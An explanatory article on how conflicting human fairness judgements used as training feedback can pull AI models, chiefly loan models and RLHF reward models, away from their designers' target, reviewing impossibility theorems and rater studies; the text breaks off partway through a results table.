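# How conflicting fairness feedback can steer AI training away from its intended outcome, and how to guard against it

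## Fairness feedback and why standards of fairness conflict

Fairness feedback is a human judgement about whether an AI system's decision or output is fair, which developers use to train or correct the system. For example, a loan model takes in an application, with details such as income, employment and age, and predicts whether the applicant would repay. People review the model's decisions and mark the ones they find unfair, and the developers retrain the model on those marks.

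Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, tried this with an open dataset of loan applications and 58 lay people. Each participant could browse up to 1,000 applications alongside the model's predictions for 20 minutes. When a participant marked a decision unfair, the researchers reversed it, added the altered case to the training data and retrained the model. They trained a pooled model on everybody's feedback and a personal model on each participant's feedback alone. The effects varied by measure and by participant.

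A rater is anyone whose judgements are used to train the model, whether a paid annotator, a user or a person affected by its decisions. The designers' target is the behaviour that the people responsible for the system have said they want from it, including any fairness standard. Feedback can pull a model away from that target even when every rater is careful and honest, because some fairness standards contradict each other mathematically.

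### Forms of feedback

The simplest form of fairness feedback is a label on a single decision, "fair" or "unfair". Some systems also let raters change feature weights, the numbers that set how much each attribute counts towards a decision. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, built a loan interface of this kind after workshops in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It showed the model's 26 attributes as bars, and users could drag a bar shorter if they thought that attribute counted for too much. A label adds one case to the training data, but a new weight, if the developers apply it to the whole model, can alter decisions about applicants the rater never looked at.

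Raters can also give feedback by comparing models. Taka and colleagues describe earlier work in which people saw a series of decisions from two models, alongside the true outcomes, and picked the model they preferred. The researchers then worked out which fairness measure best fitted those choices.

Language models also usually get feedback through comparisons, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have a model write two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response that raters tended to pick. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Views about fairness are among the many things that influence raters' choices. A rater who thinks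 that one response stereotypes a group picks the other, but the training data normally includes only the choice, not the reason for it. The reward model then scores responses in place of the raters, including responses to prompts that no rater saw.

### Measures of fairness

Most measures compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age or nationality for which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here the loan. The demographic parity ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Some studies call this ratio disparate impact.

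US employment practice judges this ratio by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Nakao and colleagues equate a ratio below 0.8 with discrimination under US law, which is too strong, because such a ratio is evidence and doesn't settle whether discrimination occurred.

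Other measures are based on errors. The true positive rate is the share accepted by the model among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share accepted among people who would not. The average odds difference is the average of the gaps between groups in these two rates. A value of 0 means no gap if the gaps are counted as absolute amounts; otherwise, a gap in one direction can cancel a gap in the other. Precision, also known as positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of accepted applicants who repay.

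Two further standards concern individuals. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) set out individual fairness, which requires that people who are alike in relevant respects be treated alike. Their framework needs a measure of how similar two applicants are for the task, and people can disagree about that as easily as about fairness itself. For example, they might disagree about whether a nurse on a temporary contract is similar to a nurse on a permanent one.

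Counterfactual fairness, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that a decision stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. Taka and colleagues tested it by changing the protected attribute in an application and checking whether the prediction changed. But the original definition uses a causal model to work out knock-on differences, such as the different job and income a woman might have had if she had been born a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

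### One model, three honest verdicts

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for a loan. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. The model accepts 50 people from group A, of whom 40 repay, and 20 from group B, of whom 16 repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Accepted, would not repay | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 4 |
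| Refused, would not repay | 40 | 76 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Raters can all measure the same model correctly and still disagree about whether it is fair. A rater who thinks that an approval should mean the same thing for everyone checks precision, finds 80% in both groups and calls the model fair. A rater who thinks that both groups should get loans at similar rates finds that the model approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a demographic parity ratio of 0.4, and calls it unfair. A third rater looks at people who would not repay, finds that they are four times as likely to be approved in group A as in group B, and also calls the model unfair. The average odds difference is 0.075, all of it from the difference in false positive rates.

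To satisfy the rater who looks at errors, the developers could loosen the standard for group B until the model accepts 16 of the 80 people there who would not repay (20%), along with the same 16 who would. Both error rates now match group A's. But half of the 32 people accepted from group B default, so precision there has dropped from 80% to 50%, and the rater who was content before now objects. The rater who counts loans is not satisfied either, because group B's selection rate is 32% and group A's is 50%, a ratio of 0.64. Raising group B's rate to 50% would mean at least 30 defaults among its 50 loans, since only 20 people in the group would repay.

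A real lender is worse off than this, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The relation behind the example takes only a few steps to derive. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay, and n for the number of applicants. The model accepts TPR × p × n people who would repay. They make up a share PPV of everyone it accepts, so for each one of them it also accepts, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would not repay. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × n people who would not repay gives the false positive rate:

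FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, so the false positive rates must differ too.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. These labels are false positives, which harm the person here but benefit them in the loan example. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the tool had equal precision for both groups. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.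 With base rates that far apart, equal precision was enough to guarantee that some error rate would differ between the groups.

She proved that when base rates differ, a yes/no classification with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (the false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate). The identity allows an exception when precision is 100%. The middle factor is then zero, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, and the true positive rates can match as well. A lender would have 100% precision if none of its borrowers defaulted, even if it refused many people who would have repaid. Another exception is a model that accepts nobody who would repay, but such a model is useless.

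Otherwise, meeting some standards means falling short on another, and the shortfall can be large. Chouldechova calculated that to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to give up equal precision. She also warned that the data include only the offenders who were caught, so if the police catch one group more often than another, the base rates in the data are wrong.

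Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate result, about scores between 0 and 1 where Chouldechova dealt with yes/no decisions. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of a group who get a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
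- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who turn out positive and y the average score of everyone else. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so p·x + (1 − p)·y = p must hold for both base rates. The left side is a straight line in p, so it can equal p at two different base rates only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

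Calibration of a score and equal precision of the decisions made from it are different properties, although the two theorems about them are easy to confuse. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports that even when scores are perfectly calibrated in each group, a lender that accepts everyone above a cut-off makes decisions with unequal precision across groups.

Neither theorem covers selection rates, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) does. It proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these criteria: the two groups have the same distribution of scores, they have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and a given score means the same thing for both. The paper notes that researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s. Its main theorem shows that as long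 as the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail some other one. The theorem is correct, but it counts almost any statistical difference between the groups as a possible failure, including differences that no rater would mind.

Accepting approximate equality does not necessarily remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that meeting their conditions approximately still requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points in precision, false positive rate and false negative rate, and found many combinations of rates that fit as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. In a Taiwanese loan dataset, where the base rates for men and women differed by only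 3.3 points, a fair selection existed however many people the lender picked. Their test on real data used known outcomes to search for a fair selection, so it doesn't show whether a trained model would find one.

In the loan example, where the groups differ by 30 points, the tolerance only slightly narrows the gap in false positive rates. If group A stays the same while group B's precision falls to 75% and its true positive rate rises to 85%, group B's false positive rate rises from 5% to about 7%, still 13 points below group A's.

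All of this assumes that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead model people who change their behaviour according to the consequences they expect from a decision. An institution can then adjust those consequences until both groups behave alike, which equalises the base rates and removes the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. But it may have to attach different consequences to the same decision depending on a person's group. In lending, that might mean different penalties for default, which many raters would also mark as unfair.

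### Why feedback departs from the designers' target

Suppose a rater marks one of the model's refusals in group B as unfair, even though nothing in the designers' target makes it unfair. There are three quite different explanations.

She may have made a mistake, perhaps by misreading the income figure or rushing. Taka and colleagues ran a second study with 66 people, and 17 responses included complaints about too much information and too little time.

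She may understand the case well and sincerely disagree because she judges it by another standard. In the same study, 31 participants chose a statement close to counterfactual fairness as their idea of a fair loan decision, 25 chose one about groups, and 9 chose individual fairness. A target built on any one of these would have gone against the stated preference of at least half the participants.

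Or she may be misreporting strategically, marking the refusal unfair even though she thinks it was fair, because she wants the final model to be more generous to group B than the other raters would make it. If she wants 30 acceptances, another rater wants 20 and the developers take the average, she can get 30 by asking for 40.

All three cases produce the same training data, one application with its outcome reversed, but they call for different remedies. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out as more raters join, but mistakes caused by a confusing screen that misleads everyone in the same direction do not. Sincere disagreement persists however many raters there are, and averaging their judgements may produce a standard that none of them holds. How much raters gain by misreporting depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure developers use to turn many judgements into one training signal.

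Feedback can't always be sorted this clearly. Taka and colleagues could not tell whether participants who marked a decision unfair meant that it was unjust or that it was wrong, and they doubt that the distinction is helpful. It probably is helpful for tracing departures, because "this person would have repaid" can sometimes be checked against repayment records, while "this person should have had the loan anyway" cannot.

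Whether a change in a model counts as a departure depends on the stated target. Suppose raters' feedback had produced the loosened model, which accepts 32 people from group B. If the lender's target was equal precision, the feedback created a 30-point gap where there had been none. If the target was equal error rates, the same feedback moved the model exactly onto it. A usable target therefore has to name the measure, the groups, the gap it will tolerate and the way of deciding who "would repay". "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague to measure against. The studies by Taka and colleagues also lacked such a target, because they treated participants as "fairness oracles" whose judgements defined what was fair. The researchers could report how each of several measures changed, but none of those changes was a departure from a target.

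A target can also be bad. A lender may have chosen equal precision because it limits losses, or may rely on repayment records that already reflect worse terms for one group. An applicant who keeps marking refusals as unfair might be pointing out one of these problems, in which case her disagreement with the target doesn't show that she is wrong. If the lender writes the target down beforehand, she at least has something definite to object to.

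## How people's judgements of fairness differ

The measures in the loan example all compare outcomes between groups. When researchers ask people without AI training what would make a decision model fair, many of the answers are about other things, such as which facts the model should be given. The same person may also apply different standards to different attributes.

### How lay people build a standard

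In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people devise their own fairness tests for a credit-rating model. Most started by going through the 20 attributes the model used, then considered who might suffer bias. Thirteen tried to imagine other people's position, and five reasoned from their own disadvantages, including one who attributed an earlier rejection to being an immigrant. Next they picked the attributes that worried them, and many changed how these divided people into groups. One participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the under-25s. Finally, they chose or invented a measure, set a tolerance and ranked their tests.

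Of the 47 criteria they produced, only 15 used a standard measure unchanged. Eight combined several measures, and six were new measures of outcomes. The other 18 were rules about procedure, such as that the model should never receive the applicant's gender, or that credit history should count for more than anything else. A rater can't easily express a rule like that by labelling single decisions. If she thinks the model shouldn't use gender, she can only mark some refusals as unfair, and retraining the model with those outcomes reversed may not change how it uses gender.

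In a similar study, *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a menu of fairness measures and analysed the 26 who judged fairness by outcomes. On average, these participants wanted to check six attributes. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, but 15 people chose whether the applicant had a telephone. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different attributes. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, and nobody chose equal selection rates. This may be partly because the screen described each measure's strengths and limitations. In the 18-person study, two people did include equal selection rates in their criteria.

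An earlier study, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021), found more consistency, with people keeping to the same fairness measure across protected attributes. But participants could choose from only three group measures, as Luo and colleagues point out, so they had less room to be inconsistent.

The 26 participants also set strict tolerances. On average, they accepted a deviation of 6% for counterfactual fairness by age, while the four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of 20%. A developer who tried to meet several such demands at once would soon run into the conflicts that the impossibility theorems describe. Ten participants also changed their priorities after spending about an hour matching measures to attributes.

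### What people know changes what they call fair

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* how much a judgement of fairness can depend on background facts. Their 85 participants, most of whom had some technical training, rated the fairness of models that detect cancer in patients of two races. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time. Participants then rated three joint models: one that is right 88% of the time for both races, one that is right 83% of the time for both, and one that is right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B.

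When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the joint model too. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the gap. They rated it clearly higher than a model with 83% accuracy for both races. Its lead over a model with 88% accuracy for both was less certain, but any lead is surprising, because the 88% model is more accurate for Race B and no less accurate for Race A. The researchers' explanation is that people took the separate models as a baseline and judged departures from it.

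The amount of training data also mattered. Participants mostly preferred to keep the gap if the race with the more accurate model had less data, but they no longer clearly preferred this if that race had 3 or 20 times as much, presumably because the extra data could have caused the gap. So a developer can get different feedback from the same raters by showing them one more line about the training data.

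How people weigh fairness against accuracy also depends on the stakes. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) reports that earlier research found people more willing to put accuracy ahead of fairness for cancer detection than for predicting how severe someone's flu will be. That research appears to be *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019).

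People may also weigh several notions of fairness at once. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, recruited 85 people to rate a tool that US transplant surgeons use when offered a kidney. It predicts how long a patient would wait for the next offer and how likely the patient is to die first. The researchers considered the three criteria from the Pokémon theorem, with surgeons' decisions in place of outcomes: independence (the same predictions in both groups), separation (the same predictions in both groups among patients for whom surgeons made the same decision) and sufficiency (the same chance of a transplant in both groups for a given prediction).

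They assumed that a rater's overall judgement is a weighted sum of three scores, β₁ × independence + β₂ × separation + β₃ × sufficiency, with weights adding up to 1, and searched for the weights that best fitted the ratings. For race the weights were 0.14, 0.44 and 0.42, so the crowd seemed to care much less about equal predictions than about how the predictions related to surgeons' decisions. For gender the weights were fairly even, at 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40.

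These weights describe the crowd as a whole and may not match any one rater's views. In the researchers' own simulations, when every rater cared only about independence, the method gave it a weight of about 0.95, which is nearly right. But when the raters were split equally among the three notions, the weights changed from one run to the next.

### How far differences follow demographic lines

If people of the same age, sex or politics shared a standard of fairness, a developer could represent the range of standards by recruiting enough raters from each group. Yokota and Nakao tested whether they do by grouping people by their preferences and then looking at their demographics. They recruited 837 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker chose 20 times between two invented job-matching models, and the researchers used these choices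 to estimate how much weight the worker gave to four measures of accuracy and three of fairness.

The workers fell into five clusters. Two clusters contained 89% of the workers and showed no clear leaning on the fairness measures, but differed over which errors to avoid. The other three, with 92 people in total, leaned in different directions on fairness. Neither gender nor political affiliation was associated with any cluster, but programming experience was. In one small cluster, 56% of workers had more than five years of programming experience, compared with 36% of the whole sample.

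This is weak evidence about the public. Twenty choices is a small number for estimating seven weights, and the smallest cluster had 22 people. Also, 95% of the workers reported having built a machine-learning model, so either the sample was very unusual or some of them answered carelessly.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower question with more data. They showed raters pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that differed only in the group they mentioned. In one pair, the first comment was a question about how many Muslims live in a town, and the second was the same question about Lutherans. Raters judged individual fairness by saying whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other.

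The researchers recruited 500 raters on MTurk and 500 on Prolific, a similar website. Each rater judged 20 pairs of comments, and at least 10 raters judged each pair. The 1,500 pairs were those that earlier raters had disagreed about most in an older set of 6,902. Raters could choose one of four answers: deleting only one comment would be unfair, deleting the first would be more justifiable, deleting the second would be more justifiable, or deleting either one alone would be justifiable. For most of the analysis, the researchers merged the last three answers into "not unfair". They also asked each rater to guess how the average American would answer.

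The table gives odds ratios for answering "not unfair". The odds are the share of "not unfair" answers divided by the share of "unfair" answers. A ratio below 1 means the group in the first column was more likely than the comparison group to want the two comments treated alike. An asterisk marks a P value below 0.05.

| Raters | Compared with | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
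| Men | Women | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| White | Non-White | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| 38 or older | Under 38 | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High school | Bachelor's degree or more | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| No high school | Bachelor's degree or more | 0.56* | 0.46* |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 | 1.25* |

Lerner and colleagues found no significant difference in raters' own views by gender, race or LGBTQ+ identity, or between Republicans and Democrats. Independents favoured equal treatment more than supporters of either party did. Raters with less education favoured it more than graduates did, although the "no high school" group had only about seven people. Older raters also favoured it more than younger ones did. In the paper's text, the age result is reversed, which doesn't match the paper's own odds ratios.

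The statistically significant differences are fairly small. On MTurk, about 44% of answers about raters' own views were "not unfair". An odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that share to 40%, and a ratio of 0.79 would lower it to 38%. The differences may also be less certain than they look, because the regression has no term for the individual rater and so treats one person's 20 answers as if they came from 20 people. The subject of the comments made at least as much difference as most traits of the raters. The odds of "not unfair" were 0.68 times as high for pairs that differed in gender as for pairs that differed in race. Because the researchers picked the pairs for disagreement, none of these figures applies to ordinary comments.

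### Classifiers trained on each group's labels

Small differences between raters could still matter if a model picked them up. Lerner and colleagues used BERT, a small language model often adapted to classify text, to train separate classifiers on the labels of women, men, White raters, non-White raters and other groups, as well as one on the pooled labels. The classifiers barely beat guessing on the contentious pairs alone, so the researchers added easier pairs from the older set. Most of those pairs were labelled only with raters' guesses about the average American's view. All the classifiers therefore learned what members of a group think other Americans would say, not what they themselves consider fair.

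The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of "unfair" labels and the percentage of "not unfair" labels that a classifier gets right. Random guessing would score about 50%.

Classifiers often did not best predict the group whose labels they were trained on. Those trained on White raters' labels predicted non-White raters' labels better (58.4%) than those trained on non-White raters' labels did (55.6%). Similarly, classifiers trained on the under-38s' labels predicted older raters' labels better (62.9%) than those trained on older raters' labels did (59.1%). The three classifiers trained on different political groups' labels all scored highest on independents. Some groups were easier to predict than others, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

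When the researchers tested the classifiers on a common set of labels, accuracy differed significantly between those trained on data from raters of different genders, races and age groups. They take this as a sign that differences between raters carry over to the model. That may be right, but the groups also supplied different amounts of data and the researchers tuned each classifier separately, so the gap may not come from the raters' views.

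The pooled model gives every label equal weight, so large groups dominate it, and it tended to do worse on combinations of traits that few raters shared. To correct this, the researchers combined the group classifiers into an ensemble that gave each demographic group one vote, regardless of how many raters it had. Across 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, the ensemble was significantly better than the pooled model on nine and significantly worse on none. For the five non-White Republican women aged 38 or older, the score rose from 44.7% to 54.8%.

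That improvement in prediction is real but limited. Two of the nine gains only brought a score up to about 50%, the level of guessing, and predictions for the under-38s as a whole didn't improve. A vote among several models also tends to beat a single model, whatever the models are trained on. The researchers would have needed a second ensemble, trained on random groups of raters, to show that giving each group equal weight caused the gains, but they didn't report one.

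### Noise, or no settled view

Because these demographic differences are small, most disagreement is between people of the same group. Some of this apparent disagreement may not reflect real differences of view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF developers ask how to combine raters' preferences before checking that the answers are preferences. They distinguish four kinds of answer: a rater may have no view and answer only because the task requires it (a "non-attitude" in survey research), form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, be confused by the task, or report a view she really holds.

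The researchers looked for raters who had contradicted themselves in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100, and one rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were, and one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

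The paper examines 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had already given conflicting scores to identical content, and classes 57% of them as non-attitudes. That figure is not a share of all feedback. The classification also relied partly on the content itself, so conflicting scores for a greeting counted as a non-attitude more or less by definition. None of the data are judgements about fairness.

Deciding who should get a scarce kidney is a closer parallel to judging fairness. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose between two hypothetical patients 60 times in a session. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

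These rates let us estimate how much disagreement noise alone can produce. If two raters lean the same way but each independently answers the other way with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 11% for e = 6% and 32% for e = 20%. So a developer who sees two raters disagree on a third of hard cases can't yet conclude that they have different standards.

Noise could account for part of Lerner and colleagues' results too. Three of their four answers counted as "not unfair", so someone who clicked at random would land on one of those three 75% of the time. If 11% of the younger raters and none of the older ones clicked at random, that would be enough to produce the age difference in raters' own views. The researchers used attention checks and threw out many poor submissions. Random clicking also can't explain the whole pattern for age, because it would have pushed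 raters' guesses about the average American in the same direction as their own views, and those guesses went the other way. It could still explain the education difference, which runs in the same direction for both raters' own views and their guesses. No rater saw the same pair twice, so nobody can work out how much of the disagreement was noise.

Repeated questions would help, if developers varied the wording, the order and the time between them:

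| What a rater does when asked again | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Contradicts herself within minutes, even on easy cases | Carelessness or a confusing task |
| Is steady on easy cases, but changes her answer to hard ones with the wording or order | No settled view |
| Is steady within each session, then moves to a new answer and stays there | A change of mind |
| Keeps giving one answer while other raters keep giving another | Different standards, different readings of the question, or deliberate misreporting |

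In the kidney study, some people probably changed how they made decisions between sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models for the same person differed more the further apart the sessions were. Random slips would have made them differ by about the same amount whatever the gap. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could be the result of reflection or boredom.

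A developer who drops inconsistent raters may change the outcome as well as clean the data. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, and when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Tong and colleagues filtered respondents to their cancer survey using repeated questions and checks for speed and near-identical ratings. Of the 380 people who began, 186 did not finish and only 85 passed every check. The results therefore describe people with fairly steady opinions, who may be a minority on such an unfamiliar question.

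Repeating a question also cannot show what a rater means by a consistent answer. In Lerner and colleagues' survey, 8.5% of raters said that every pair should be treated alike. They would have passed any test of consistency, but they often explained in writing that they opposed moderation altogether, which is a view about deleting comments rather than about the groups the comments mention.

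## What happened when loan models were retrained on people's feedback

### From a mark to a changed decision

Suppose a loan model refuses a 24-year-old with a part-time job, and a rater marks the refusal unfair. The developers copy the application, label the copy "accept", add it to the training data and retrain the model. Because the training data now includes one more accepted applicant like this, the new model may also be more likely to accept other young part-time workers.

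The extra case changes decisions only if it counts for enough. For example, a decision tree might group the applicant with 60 similar past borrowers, of whom 20 repaid. The tree gives everyone in that group a 33% chance of repaying and refuses anyone below 50%. One extra "accept" raises the estimate to 21 out of 61, or 34%, so the tree still refuses the whole group. If the developers count the extra case as 40 cases, the estimate rises to 60 out of 100 and the tree accepts the whole group.

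Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*, seem to have given feedback a lot of weight. They adjusted the training data so that the feedback and the original cases contributed equally. If this means that the two sets had equal total weight, then with 10,000 original cases and ten marked ones, each marked case would count as much as 1,000 original ones.

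When a rater objects to the model's decision, the developers should use the reverse of that decision as the training label, rather than the reverse of the applicant's repayment record. Suppose the model refuses a past borrower who repaid, and a rater objects. Reversing her repayment record would add a case labelled "did not repay", and the model would learn to refuse people like her, which is the opposite of what the rater wanted.

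The effect of changing feature weights depends on the model. Nakao and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of acceptance. Developers can put a rater's weights straight into the formula, which moves some applicants across the 50% line. Taka and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost picks a random selection of attributes for a tree, and its feature weights only affect how likely each attribute is to be picked. A rater who raises the weight of "income" gets it picked more often, but doesn't set how much it counts in the final decision.

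### Changing weights and the nationality gap

Nakao and colleagues obtained 1,000 past loan decisions from a financial company. They trained the model on 700 and showed participants the other 300. The selection rate for foreigners was 0.854 times the rate for citizens in the company's decisions and 0.718 times in the model's, so the model had widened the gap. The model's balanced accuracy was only 62%.

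The researchers dropped 155 people who had rushed or barely used the interface, which left 388. They didn't tell participants that nationality was a problem, and participants never saw what their changes did to the model. Of the remaining participants, 230 changed weights, on an average of 3.7 applications each.

For the pooled result, the researchers averaged the weights that people had suggested for each application and used those averages to decide it. Applications that nobody had adjusted kept the original weights. The parity ratio for nationality rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the four-fifths line. The researchers also built a personal model for each of the 230 people by averaging that person's suggested weights across applications. Of these models, 115 raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and the other 115 lowered it, to 0.63 on average.

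The pooled and personal figures are not quite comparable, because the pooled system used different weights for different applicants rather than a single model. It could therefore treat two identical applicants differently if raters had adjusted only one of them, and it had no weights for a new applicant. The 230 people made about 850 adjustments, an average of fewer than three for each of the 300 applications, so many of the averages probably came from only a few people.

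People split evenly between raising and lowering the ratio, as you would expect if they were not aiming at the nationality gap at all. The weights they suggested for nationality also fit this explanation, because they did not differ significantly between people who raised the ratio and people who lowered it. The clearest differences were in the weights for credit risk and type of loan. There was weaker evidence of a difference for years as a customer of the bank (P = 0.07), which people who raised the ratio weighted negatively on average and people who lowered it weighted positively. If, as seems likely, foreigners had usually been customers for less time, a rater who wanted to reward loyal customers would have widened the nationality gap without changing the weight for nationality.

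The researchers concluded that participants had spotted the problem. On average, participants marked 24% of the decisions on foreigners' applications "unfair", compared with 16% for citizens'. But of the 2,637 "unfair" marks, 58% were on citizens whom the model had accepted and only 14% were on foreigners whom it had refused. If the researchers had retrained the model with these decisions reversed, most of the new cases would have trained it to refuse citizens.

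That could raise the ratio without helping any foreigners. If a model accepts 50% of citizens and 36% of foreigners, the ratio is 0.72. Cutting the citizens' rate to 44% while the foreigners' rate stays at 36% raises the ratio to 0.82.

A rise can also go too far, because a ratio above 1 means that foreigners get loans more often than citizens. Some of the personal models must have passed that point. If all 115 higher ratios had been between 0.718 and 1, with a mean of 0.91, their standard deviation could not have been more than about 0.13, but it was 0.15. A ratio above 1.39 would be further from equality than the original model's, with citizens now worse off, but Nakao and colleagues counted every rise as an improvement. Taka and colleagues always divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's, so their ratio can't exceed 1, but it also can't show when a different group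 has become the worst off.

### Why averaging helped, and when it would not

Averaging works well when people lean the same way overall and their other differences are unrelated enough to cancel out. People here showed some signs of leaning the same way. Those who raised the ratio did so by about 0.19 on average, and those who lowered it did so by about 0.09, so even the average of the personal ratios was 0.77, above the starting point.

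Nakao and colleagues also grouped participants by their country's scores on cultural traits, such as tolerance of uncertainty, and pooled the suggestions within each group. The ratio rose for every group, to between 0.79 and 0.89. The rise across groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups overlapped and 345 of the 388 participants came from Europe. Three groups ended just below the four-fifths threshold, so the choice of participants could determine whether the model met it.

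Averaging feedback preserves a tendency that most raters share, whether it is harmful or helpful. If most raters had wanted to reward long-standing customers, the pooled weights would have rewarded them too, regardless of the effect on foreigners.

Averaging can even create a gap that none of the personal models had, because a model accepts or refuses applicants at a cut-off. In a made-up example, two of four citizens have both a good income and savings, and the other two have neither. Of four foreigners, two have only a good income and two have only savings. One rater's model counts only income and another's counts only savings, so each accepts two citizens and two foreigners, a ratio of 1. Averaging their weights gives half a point each for a good income and for savings. With a cut-off of 0.6, the averaged model accepts two citizens and no foreigners. With a cut-off of 0.4, it accepts two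 citizens and all four foreigners, a ratio of 2.

### Reversing labels: 58 people who could not see the effect

In their first study, Taka and colleagues tried three ways of adding feedback to the training data. The first added decisions marked "unfair" with their labels reversed and decisions marked "fair" unchanged. The second used only the "unfair" marks. The third used both kinds of mark and feature weights, but only from the 49 people who had supplied weights. Because it left out the other nine people's marks, comparing it with the other two doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

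Taka and colleagues published two analyses of this feedback, first in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback* and then in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*. Both started from the same parity ratios (0.76 for gender, 0.65 for marital status and 0.46 for age), but the effects of pooling everyone's feedback differed. The table shows the percentage change in each ratio, with the earlier analysis first.

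| Feedback added | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
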